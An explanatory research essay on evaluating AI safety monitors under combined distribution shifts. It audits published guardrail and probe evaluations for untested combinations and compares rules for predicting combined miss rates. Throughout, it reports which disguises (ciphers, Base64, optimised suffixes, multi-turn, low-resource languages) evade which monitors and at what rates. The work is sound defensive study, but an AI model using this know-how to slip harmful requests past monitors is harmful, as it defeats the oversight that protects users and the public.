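# Testing safety monitors under combined distribution shifts

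## Safety monitors, distribution shifts and the habit of testing one shift at a time

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and flags harmful use. It reads users' prompts to a language model, the model's responses, or its internal activations. Researchers also call it a guardrail, a detector or a safety classifier. Developers need monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only most of the time. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The developer decides what happens after a flag. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes monitors for its model Claude Fable 5 that block a flagged cybersecurity request and send it to a less capable model.

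Testers usually try a monitor on one kind of unusual input at a time, such as jailbreaks, prompts in another language or long documents. But a real prompt can be unusual in several ways at once, for example by being long, in Swahili and partly encoded.

### Three kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to judge prompts or responses against a written policy. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known open guard models. Companies also build their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's small Haiku model to judge each response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmless without the prompt.

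An activation probe is far smaller than a language-model monitor. As a language model processes text, it turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The probe is a classifier on those lists. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and averages the sums over all tokens. Because the model has already computed the hidden states, the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. However, a probe works only with the model whose hidden states it reads.

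A prompted language model needs no training. Someone writes instructions, appends the text, sends both to a general-purpose model and parses the reply. In the setup of Kramár and colleagues, the model returns a verdict without a score, so only the instructions can be adjusted afterwards.

Deployed systems combine these types of monitor. In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute classifies the clear cases, and a monitor that uses more compute handles the doubtful ones. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, one probe screens all traffic, and a second probe and a guard model together classify whatever the first probe escalates. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

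### From score to decision

Most guard models and all probes produce a numerical score, and the monitor flags every item that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag (recall is one minus this rate). The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign items that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

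Anthropic openly made this trade with Fable 5, setting its cybersecurity monitors to block many requests that were probably benign. This "safety margin" annoys users but leaves fewer harmful requests undetected. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Retraining can make a monitor better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, which reduces one type of error without increasing the other. Moving the threshold reduces one type only by increasing the other, though not necessarily by the same amount. Accepting a few more false alarms may prevent many misses or hardly any.

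The usual way to set a threshold uses only benign data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile: for a tolerable false-alarm rate α, it is the score that a share α of benign prompts exceed. With 1,000 benign prompts and α = 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are rare compared with ordinary use.

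A monitor's threshold is specific to the data used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on curated instructions, then ran the same monitors on prompts from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the underlying language model, even though the user prompts involved no attacks and were just messier than the curated instructions.

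Many papers report AUROC instead of error rates at a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, and a monitor can rank items well and still fail at its threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, probe and threshold fixed and updated the underlying language model. In the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058. AUROC can also hide missed harmful prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. Under attack it blocked none of the harmful prompts, because the attack had pushed their scores into the benign range. Anyone relying on a monitor therefore needs to know its false-alarm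 and miss rates at the deployed threshold.

### Shifts, factors, levels and cells

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a monitor receives and the data developers used to train it or set its threshold. Some shifts occur naturally, such as when a user writes in Bengali, pastes in an entire codebase, or continues a conversation for fifty turns. Attackers can also create shifts deliberately, for example by having another model reword a request, encode it, or present it as role-play.

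Static distribution shift and adaptive attack differ more in how inputs are selected than in the text itself. A harmful request in Bengali may come from a Bengali speaker or from an English speaker who hopes the monitor is weaker in Bengali, and the monitor receives the same text in both cases. But an attacker can try many changes and keep the one that works. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, therefore treats the two as separate things to test, each of which can expose failures that the other does not.

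Whether a shift harms performance also depends on the monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports on about twenty harmful prompts with suffixes that an optimiser had tuned against one classifier. That classifier scored them as safe, near 0.01. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary text.

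To talk about several shifts at once it helps to lay them out as a grid. A factor is a dimension along which inputs can shift, such as language. A level is one value of it, such as Swahili. A cell is one combination of levels, one from each factor, with its own harmful and benign test items and so its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. Here are two languages by two encodings (Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols):

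| | Plain text | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Baseline | One shift: tested |
| Swahili | One shift: tested | **Two shifts: left empty** |

A single-shift test fills the baseline cell and the two cells that differ from it in one factor. A combined-shift test also fills the lower-right cell, where both factors differ from the baseline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor misses 5% of harmful items at baseline, 15% in Swahili and 20% in Base64. Its miss rate on Swahili text encoded in Base64, which has not been tested, could still be almost anything. If the monitor flags any text that looks encoded, the underlying language hardly matters and the miss rate may stay near 20%. If it has to decode the text and then understand it, weak decoding and weak Swahili could together raise the miss rate to 80%. Any figure calculated from the three measured rates is a reference prediction,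 and its accuracy depends on the rule used to calculate it.

### Attack success, misses and end-to-end failure

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the target model answers harmfully. It measures the target model, so a study can report it without using a monitor. The miss rate measures the monitor. An end-to-end failure is a harmful request that the model answers usefully and the monitor does not flag, and these failures do the damage in deployment.

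The names in the literature do not help. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of monitors with its own benchmark, use "attack success rate" both for the bare model and for the model with a monitor in front, and the second of these is end-to-end failure. Their "pass guardrail rate" is the miss rate when the monitor reads prompts. Four of their attack sets, with WildGuard reading the prompts sent to the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, give this:

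| Attack set (number of items) | Attack success, no monitor | Miss rate | End-to-end failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised suffixes (100) | 13.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali (315) | 4.4% | 79.7% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild (1,000) | 7.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Multi-turn conversations (600) | 22.7% | 75.7% | 15.0% |

Both models date from 2024, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about current systems. From the first row to the second, attack success falls by two thirds while the miss rate rises about fortyfold. Bengali is the worst of the four problems for the monitor, although it would rank as the least serious on the first column of numbers alone. From the second row to the third, attacks succeed more often, but both the miss rate and the end-to-end rate drop.

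Nor can one get the last column by multiplying the other two. For the suffixes, 13.0% times 2.0% is about 0.3%, yet the true figure is 2.0%, because the two prompts that got past WildGuard both worked on the model. In general,

end-to-end failure rate = miss rate × attack success rate among the missed items,

and the second term can differ a lot from the overall attack success rate. Sometimes it doesn't. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests detectors for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), found that attacks succeeded at rates of 0.39 to 0.44 when the detectors missed them and 0.37 to 0.46 when they caught them. There, multiplying would have been about right. But the only way to know is to run the model and the monitor on the same items and count.

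The Bengali row also shows that a system can score well end to end even when its monitor is useless. The model gave 14 harmful answers both without WildGuard and with WildGuard checking the prompts, so the low count was due entirely to the model's own refusals or its poor Bengali. When WildGuard read the responses instead, Wang and colleagues list a pass rate of only 3.5%, but this is a share of all 315 requests, most of which never produced a harmful answer. If the model answered the same way in both runs, WildGuard let through about 11 of the 14 harmful answers, again a miss rate of nearly 80%.

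Under heavy disguise, how often an attack evades the monitor can differ from how often it leads to harm, because what confuses the monitor often confuses the model as well. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two attacks that had evaded an earlier generation of Anthropic's monitors. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Answers from a model in that state may be of little use. The gap between 32.3% and 49% is worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less. A robot must also physically carry out the harmful action, so *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how often a malicious instruction gets past the monitor separately from how often the robot then brings about the hazard.

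### Why testers vary one thing at a time

The obvious reason to test one shift at a time is cost. With five factors of four levels each, single-shift testing needs 16 cells, one for the baseline and three for each factor, while the full grid needs 1,024. At 200 harmful and 200 benign items per cell, the single-shift test needs 6,400 items and the full grid 409,600. Someone who reads the relevant language would have to check many of them. Some levels are expensive on their own. The long prompts used by Kramár and colleagues averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and training a probe on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

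A better reason to test one shift at a time is that the tester can tell what caused a change in the results. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 850 harmful requests through a detector on Llama-3, once with an adversarial suffix attached and once with it removed. The detector caught 0.7% of the requests with the suffix and 96.9% without it. Only the suffix differed, so it must account for the gap. If they had also translated the requests, they could not have told whether a low score came from the suffix or the translation.

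The habit also comes from the way benchmarks are assembled. Different teams publish suffix attacks, multilingual sets and sets of conversations, and whoever tests a monitor collects these and gives each its own column. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues has a column for Bengali and a column for optimised suffixes, but none for both together. Tehabsim and colleagues report twelve families of attack separately. In image recognition, where shifts have been studied for longer, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that most research evaluates a single shift.

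Testers also tend to measure defences one at a time, which can give a poor estimate of how they behave together. Alotaibi and Ahmed used measurements of seven individual safeguards to estimate that the full stack would refuse 60% of benign requests, but it refused 83%. Ordinary test design can mislead even when nothing is combined. Fomin found that testing a classifier on new items from its training datasets overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, compared with testing on datasets it had never seen.

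Attackers have no reason to vary one thing at a time. The two attacks that lowered Claude's science scores each split a request into scattered pieces and disguised the answer. A monitor that scores well on each shift alone may therefore be much less reliable than those scores suggest. The practical question is how much less reliable, and for which combinations. Jeon and colleagues found that concurrent shifts typically hurt image models more than single shifts, but with exceptions.

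## Finding the combinations an existing evaluation never tested

Before running new tests, it makes sense to find out what the published ones already cover. The way to do this is to redraw an evaluation as a grid, which takes only the paper and no access to the monitor:

1. List every test set for which the authors report a separate error rate.
2. Assign each set a level on every factor, including the factors the authors never varied. A set of jailbreaks also has a language, a length and a number of turns.
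3. Put the harmful sets in one grid and the benign sets in another, and write the error rate and the number of items in each cell.
4. Read the appendices before marking a cell as empty, since authors often put extra conditions there.

An ordinary results table hides the gaps. Nine columns of results look thorough until someone sorts them by factor.

### The evaluation of the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested each probe on nine sets of prompts, five harmful and four benign.

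The baseline harmful set consists of short attack requests that security experts collected and labelled. For the long-context set, the team placed harmful requests before, after or among whole code repositories. The multi-turn set contains synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become malicious. For the set of known jailbreaks, the team applied published text transformations to the short attacks. For the last set, which they call automated red teaming, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. A rewrite can accidentally make a request harmless, so they had a grading model check that Gemini's answers were still harmful.

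The benign sets contain short and long samples of ordinary traffic, along with harmless security questions in short and multi-turn form. The team chose the security questions because they resemble attacks.

The nine sets fall into a grid of three prompt structures by five types of content. The first three columns below give the miss rates of the probe that the team selected for further experiments, and the last two give its false-alarm rates:

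| Structure | Plain attack | Known jailbreak | Automated red teaming | Ordinary traffic | Harmless security question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Long | 3.03% | **empty** | **empty** | 1.23% | **empty** |
| Multi-turn | 26.25% | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** | 11.48% |

Every empty cell on the harmful side combines two shifts, so the evaluation tests only one shift at a time, even with nine test sets. The appendices don't cover the missing combinations. One repeats the same nine test sets with thresholds chosen under a different weighting of errors. Another tests the probes on public datasets about subjects such as news topics and ethics, and a third describes the red teaming in more detail, which again starts from short attacks.

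The empty cells for benign prompts matter too. A security engineer might paste in an entire codebase and ask what vulnerabilities it has. The study gives no false-alarm rate for long, harmless security questions like this one.

The grid also hides a gap because "structure" merges two factors, length and number of turns. A prompt can be long, have many turns, or both, as in a day-long coding session. With length and turns as separate factors, the harmful side has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells, and the study fills five of them. Of the other seven, five combine two shifts and two combine three. An auditor who copies the study's categories will miss gaps of this kind. Language is another factor, and none of the nine sets isolates it.

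Some of these cells look fairly easy to fill. The jailbreaks are functions that turn one piece of text into another, and the long-context procedure accepts any harmful request, so the team could have run one on the output of the other. Cost may explain why they didn't. They list 17,108 jailbreak items in the test set, which at 900,000 tokens each would total about 15 billion tokens, so they would have needed to use a sample.

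The grid should also record what the monitor was trained on. The training data included 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 examples, but no long prompts, jailbreaks or red-team items. The team set every threshold on short prompts. The multi-turn cell, with a 26.25% miss rate, is therefore the only shifted harmful cell that the monitor had any training for.

The other is the number of items, which can be hard to establish. One appendix lists 1,718 long-context attacks for testing, while another passage gives 436 after the team removed requests that overlapped with the training data. Nearly all the published long-context miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a set of 231 items, so 3.03% would be seven misses. By the same reasoning, the 11.48% false-alarm rate on multi-turn conversations would be seven out of 61, and rates based on so few items are imprecise.

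### A shift can help a monitor

It is tempting to treat the baseline as the easy case and every shift as an added difficulty. But the selected probe missed fewer long attacks than short ones, and fewer jailbroken attacks than plain ones. Other monitors in the same study reacted to the same shifts very differently:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team items missed | False alarms, short traffic | False alarms, long traffic |
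|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention-trained probe that takes maximums | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

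The long-context results follow from how each probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The mean linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so 899,950 harmless tokens outweigh a harmful request of fifty, and the probe misses nearly all such requests. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt and has much the same problem. The selected probe computes a weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and reports the highest. Adding code to the prompt creates more windows, which can raise the maximum but can't dilute a window that already scores high.

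That also means a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain one suspicious window. The selected probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic rose from 0.7% to 1.23%, which is tolerable. The probe in the fourth row adds up the highest token score from each of its attention heads. It missed none of the long attacks, but that means little because it also flagged 44% of ordinary long traffic.

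Part of the selected probe's drop in miss rate from 8.58% to 3.03% may also come from the choice of requests, because the long-context attacks use different requests from the short ones, and those could be easier to spot. The mean linear probe's jump to 99.13% is much too large for the change in requests to explain. The jailbreak comparison is cleaner because the team applied the jailbreaks to the short attacks. With both probes reading the same model's hidden states on the same items, the selected probe's miss rate fell from 8.58% to 2.41%, while the mean linear probe's rose from 13.69% to 70.48%.

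When a jailbreak makes an attack easier to catch, it is probably because the jailbreak itself looks suspicious. One could test this by wrapping harmless requests in the same jailbreaks and checking whether the probe flags those too. The study has no such set, so it can't show whether the probe responds to the harmful content or only to the jailbreak.

The ranking of monitors also changes from column to column. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and red-team items as the selected probe, but twice as many long attacks and more than three times as many jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues also combine all nine columns into one weighted test error, which is 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe. That average covers only the filled cells, so it gives no reason to prefer Flash for an empty one, such as a jailbreak inside a long document.

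### The same audit on guardrail benchmarks

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 monitors: 13 guard models, and the general-purpose model Mistral-7B with two different prompts. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in English. They altered the requests with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and euphemisms. They also applied four kinds of attack: jailbreak templates, nested fictional scenes, scrambled requests inside a programming task, and machine-optimised suffixes.

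The four alterations and four attacks can be combined into 16 pairs, but the study tests none of them. Single shifts alone caused many misses. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard model at the time, missed 1% of the plain harmful requests. It missed 32% when the researchers rewrote them as euphemisms and 54% when they added one optimised token. With ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, it missed 74%.

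The tables in this study include rows labelled "best", in which the attacker tries each variant separately and uses whichever works for each request. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of requests averaged over 84 jailbreak templates, but 100% in the "best" row, because every request got through with at least one template. This row could be mistaken for a test of combined templates, but each item contained only one.

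The programming attack combines two shifts, since every item places a scrambled request inside a programming task. Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 16% and 81% of these items, depending on the variant. But the researchers never tested the programming task with an unscrambled request, or the same scrambling without the task. Their results therefore can't show how much each part contributed, or whether the two together raised the miss rate more than their separate effects would predict. An auditor should mark such a cell as bundled, because it shows how well a monitor handles that particular attack but not whether the shifts compound.

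The study's best feature is that it also puts harmless requests through most of the same changes, the control that the Gemini jailbreaks lacked. IBM's Granite Guardian models show why this matters. When the requests were in Morse code, the two original version 3 models did this:

| Monitor | Harmful Morse requests missed | Harmless Morse requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 100% |
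| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 100% | 0% |

Neither model could tell harmful Morse from harmless Morse. The smaller one flagged all of it and the larger one flagged none, so miss rates alone would make the smaller model look perfect and the larger one useless. The newer Granite Guardian 3.1 8B had a similar problem with leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters. It missed no harmful requests but flagged 92% of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags text because it is disguised may well have a low miss rate on combined disguises too, because they look even stranger. The problem would show up only if the combined cell included benign items.

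Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. All the prompts are single-turn and in English, and the categories describe where a prompt came from or how it presents the request, so they form one row on a grid. Some of the jailbreaks Young took from online collections probably combine several tricks, but without a separate error rate for them, the cells for those combinations stay empty.

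Young did fully cross one pair of factors, the monitors' instructions and the test prompts. Five monitors classified all 1,445 prompts under each of seven instruction templates. For Google's ShieldGemma-2B, accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template. However, the published table gives only one accuracy per template, averaged over every category, so a reader can't tell whether a bad template lowers accuracy mainly on one kind of attack. The data for a breakdown by category exist, so it may be worth asking an author for one before building new test items.

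The study's main finding is that monitors were less accurate on 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as business or research, than on public benchmark prompts. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and from 51.1% to 24.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a monitor that lets almost everything through gets a much higher score on the public set.

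The published totals allow a rough correction for the different mix of harmful and benign prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the change in mix. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so it did detect harmful prompts less well in the new set. Separate grids for harmful and benign items avoid this problem because no cell combines the two.

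Wang and colleagues' benchmark runs 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks, but none of its items are multi-turn conversations in Bengali. Its benign items don't include either shift on its own. The false-alarm rates come from two sets of ordinary instructions, so they can't show how often these monitors flag harmless Bengali. Other researchers have tested guardrails on multi-turn conversations written in cipher, so it is possible to test such combinations.

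One crossing in this benchmark is easy to overlook. Some of its attacks use fixed prompts, while others adapt the prompts to the system's responses. Both kinds occur with one turn and with several. These are the miss rates of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, when it reads the prompts:

| | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 0.9% (jailbreaks collected in the wild) | 2.0% and 7.0% (two attacks) |
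| Multi-turn | 74.0% | 96.0% |

All four cells contain results, including the one that combines both shifts, but the differences between them are hard to attribute because each cell uses a different attack method and the fixed sets use different underlying requests from the adaptive ones. The rise from 74% to 96% might come from adaptation, a better way of steering conversations, or the requests. To measure the effect of combining the shifts, the tester has to use the same requests in all four cells.

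### What developers publish

A developer's summary figures often can't be placed on a grid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a single percentage for the whole set doesn't show how many items combine shifts, if any do. It also measures the model's refusals, not the miss rate of OpenAI's separate classifiers.

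Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some vulnerability discovery. This scope helps an auditor decide which items count as harmful, but the auditor needs an error rate to fill a cell. The auditor also cannot tell from either company's statement whether that company tested combined shifts.

An auditor checking the system cards of newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, needs a miss rate on items that combine two named shifts and a false-alarm rate on benign items that combine the same two. Separate "multilingual" and "multi-turn" results don't count, and neither does a pooled figure for "diverse jailbreaks" unless the card breaks it down by combination.

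Results for a whole system of safeguards need the same care, because an attacker can target several layers at once. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time against a layered pipeline, while one designed for its layers succeeded 71% of the time.

### An experiment that stacked two shifts

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested some combinations of shifts, though they used their probe to look for reasoning errors, not harm. They gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by meaningless filler, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. Models often answered wrongly even though a probe could read the correct action from their hidden states. The researchers therefore used disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning that the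 answer was wrong.

They measured how much better the probe's warning separated wrong answers from right ones than the model's own confidence did, by subtracting the confidence's AUROC from the probe's. A positive difference means the probe helps. After training the probe, they froze it and changed the vocabulary, the filler text ("prose") or the amount of interference ("load"). They also tested two combinations, each changing two of these together.

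Across six models the mean advantage was +0.100 under the three single shifts. When the researchers stacked two shifts, the advantage stayed positive on five of the six. The means in the stacked cells work out at about +0.074 and +0.073, which looks like a mild general decline. Separating out the sixth model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gives a different picture:

| Condition | Mean of the other five models | OLMoE-1B-7B |
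|---|---|---|
| No shift | +0.141 | +0.018 |
| New vocabulary | +0.124 | +0.039 |
| New prose | +0.119 | +0.032 |
| New load | +0.086 | +0.085 |
| New vocabulary and prose | +0.105 | −0.081 |
| New load and prose | +0.118 | −0.149 |

For the other five models, combining shifts made little difference on average. New load and new prose together left the probe with a larger advantage than new load alone. For OLMoE, each single shift increased the advantage, but both combinations reduced it to well below zero. With only single-shift tests, the one warning sign would have been that OLMoE had the smallest advantage to begin with.

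The study tests one small model on an artificial task, so it can't show how often safety monitors fail in the same way. The advantage is a difference between two scores, so it can fall because the probe's warnings got worse or because the model's own confidence became a better guide. The published numbers don't separate these two causes. The audit also applies to this study, which tests six of the eight possible combinations of its three two-level factors. The missing combinations are new vocabulary with new load, and all three shifts at once.

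## What single-shift scores can and cannot predict

To estimate an empty cell from the filled cells around it, an auditor has to make an assumption about how the shifts combine. That assumption can't be derived from the single-shift rates.

### Why the single-shift rates are not enough

Suppose a monitor catches 75% of a set of harmful requests in Swahili and 75% of the same set in Base64. It catches 75% of the requests under both shifts if it misses the same quarter each time, but only 50% if it misses two entirely different quarters. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses the same percentages to explain why testers should run the same items through every condition and count the overlap.

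Even the overlap doesn't determine what happens when both shifts are present. A monitor might catch a request in Swahili or in Base64, but miss it in Swahili encoded in Base64. Sawada and Kasahara call this an emergent failure. They also describe compensated successes, where a monitor fails on an item under at least one of the shifts alone but succeeds under the combination.

They counted both in six robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each policy attempted 400 matched set-ups at each of three severities, under each of six perturbations (such as different lighting or a moved camera) and then under all six at once. In some conditions the two kinds of change nearly cancelled, so the combined success rate was about what the overlap of the single tests implied. Yet up to 29.0% of the set-ups had changed outcome, so a prediction can get the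 overall rate right and still be wrong about that many individual set-ups.

### Four rules for predicting a combined cell

Testers predict combined cells anyway, and four rules cover most of what they do. Write m₀ for the baseline miss rate, m_A and m_B for the miss rates under each shift alone, and r for the matching recalls (one minus the miss rate). The last column applies each rule to the invented monitor from earlier, which misses 5% of harmful requests at baseline, 15% in Swahili and 20% in Base64:

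| Rule | Formula | Predicted miss rate, Swahili in Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single shift | m_AB = the larger of m_A and m_B | 20.0% |
| Adding the increases in miss rate | m_AB = m_A + m_B − m₀ | 30.0% |
| Multiplying the retained recall | r_AB = r_A × r_B ÷ r₀ | 28.4% |
| Adding on the log-odds scale | logit(m_AB) = logit(m_A) + logit(m_B) − logit(m₀) | 45.6% |

The same three measurements give predictions from 20% to 46%, depending only on the rule.

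The **worst single shift** rule assumes that the harder shift already causes every miss the easier one would cause. It fails when the two shifts hide different requests. It is still a useful baseline, because a combined miss rate above it is worse than any single-shift result. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires a pair of jailbreaks to outperform each attack used alone.

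*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, bases its "weakest-single gap" on this rule. The gap is the success rate under a combination of shifts minus the lowest success rate under any one of them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that a negative gap doesn't by itself establish an interaction, since independent failures also accumulate. But some of its gaps are too large for independent failures to explain. Three combinations cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although success under the individual shifts was 69.6% to 99.2%. Even if success under every shift had been 69.6%, independent failures would have left about 48% success for two shifts and 34% for three.

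**Adding the increases** in miss rate from each shift assumes that each shift causes its own new misses and that these never fall on the same request. This assumption can't hold when the rates are high. If two shifts each raise the miss rate from 5% to 60%, adding the increases predicts a combined miss rate of 115%.

**Multiplying the retained recall.** In the example, the monitor keeps 85/95 of its baseline recall under Swahili and 80/95 under Base64. Multiplying 95% by both fractions gives 71.6%. This rule assumes that each shift independently hides a fixed share of the requests the monitor would otherwise catch. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing image and language classifiers, illustrates the rule with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three perturbations, which multiply to 0.504 for all three together. Multiplying accuracies directly counts the baseline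 misses more than once if the baseline is imperfect, so the Swahili and Base64 calculation divides each recall by the baseline recall r₀.

The independence rule can predict too many misses or too few. If some requests are hard to detect under any shift, those the monitor still catches in Swahili are mostly easy ones, which Base64 is less likely to hide, so the rule predicts too many misses. It predicts too few if Swahili also weakens the signal in the requests the monitor still catches, because Base64 can then hide them more easily. The formula can also give impossible values when shifts help the monitor. If recall is 80% at baseline and 95% under each shift, it predicts 113% for the two combined.

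One way to predict the miss rate under two combined shifts is to add their effects on the log-odds (logit) scale, which is the same as multiplying their effects on the odds of a miss. These odds are the number of misses divided by the number of catches, so a 5% miss rate means odds of 1 to 19. Swahili multiplies those odds by 3.35 and Base64 by 4.75, which gives a predicted miss rate of 45.6% for both together. This method assumes that a shift multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else has changed, as does logistic regression without an interaction term.

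This rule never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, but it depends heavily on the baseline, where misses are few. With the single-shift rates still at 15% and 20% and a baseline test of 200 items, the prediction is 68% if the monitor misses four items and 90% if it misses one. The same change moves the adding rule's prediction by only 1.5 points. If the monitor misses none, the log-odds formula requires dividing by zero.

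### How shifts can add in the score and compound in the misses

A monitor that compares a score with a threshold can produce compounding misses even when the shifts don't affect each other at all. Suppose the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its mean 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold. The monitor misses the requests in the tail below the threshold. Now let each shift lower every score by one standard deviation. After k shifts,

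miss rate = Φ(k − 2.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The table compares the resulting miss rates with what each rule would predict from the baseline and single-shift rates:

| Shifts | Mean score relative to threshold | Actual miss rate | Worst single | Adding | Multiplying | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
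| 0 | +2.5 | 0.6% | | | | |
| 1 | +1.5 | 6.7% | | | | |
| 2 | +0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.4% | 45.1% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 90.4% |

Multiplying the fractions of recall retained under each single shift predicts a recall of about 88% under two shifts and 82% under three, but the actual figures are 69% and 31%. Each shift lowers the score by the same amount, yet the first adds 6 points to the miss rate, the second 24 and the third 38. This happens because the scores follow a bell curve. The first shift moves only the thin tail below the threshold, while the later shifts move the dense middle below it.

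The single-shift tests look reassuring because they measure only how many requests have crossed the threshold, not how close the others have come to it. Requests that start between one and two standard deviations above the threshold are caught under either shift alone but missed when the two are combined. They make up 24% of all requests and 78% of the misses under the combined shifts. Sawada and Kasahara found a similar proportion for one of their robot policies. When mild perturbations were combined, 75% of its failures were on set-ups where it had succeeded under every perturbation alone. That fits a gradual loss of margin, though a robot policy has no single threshold and other mechanisms could produce the same figure.

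If the scores are normally distributed and both shifts only lower their mean, multiplying predicts too much recall wherever the mean starts. The log-odds rule predicts too little in this example, because extreme scores are rarer under a normal distribution than the rule implies. If this model is right, the combined miss rate can be found by converting each miss rate into the mean's distance from the threshold, subtracting the reduction caused by each shift from the original distance, and converting the result back. For the monitor with a miss rate of 5% without shifts, and 15% and 20% under the individual shifts, this gives a combined miss rate of 40.8%.

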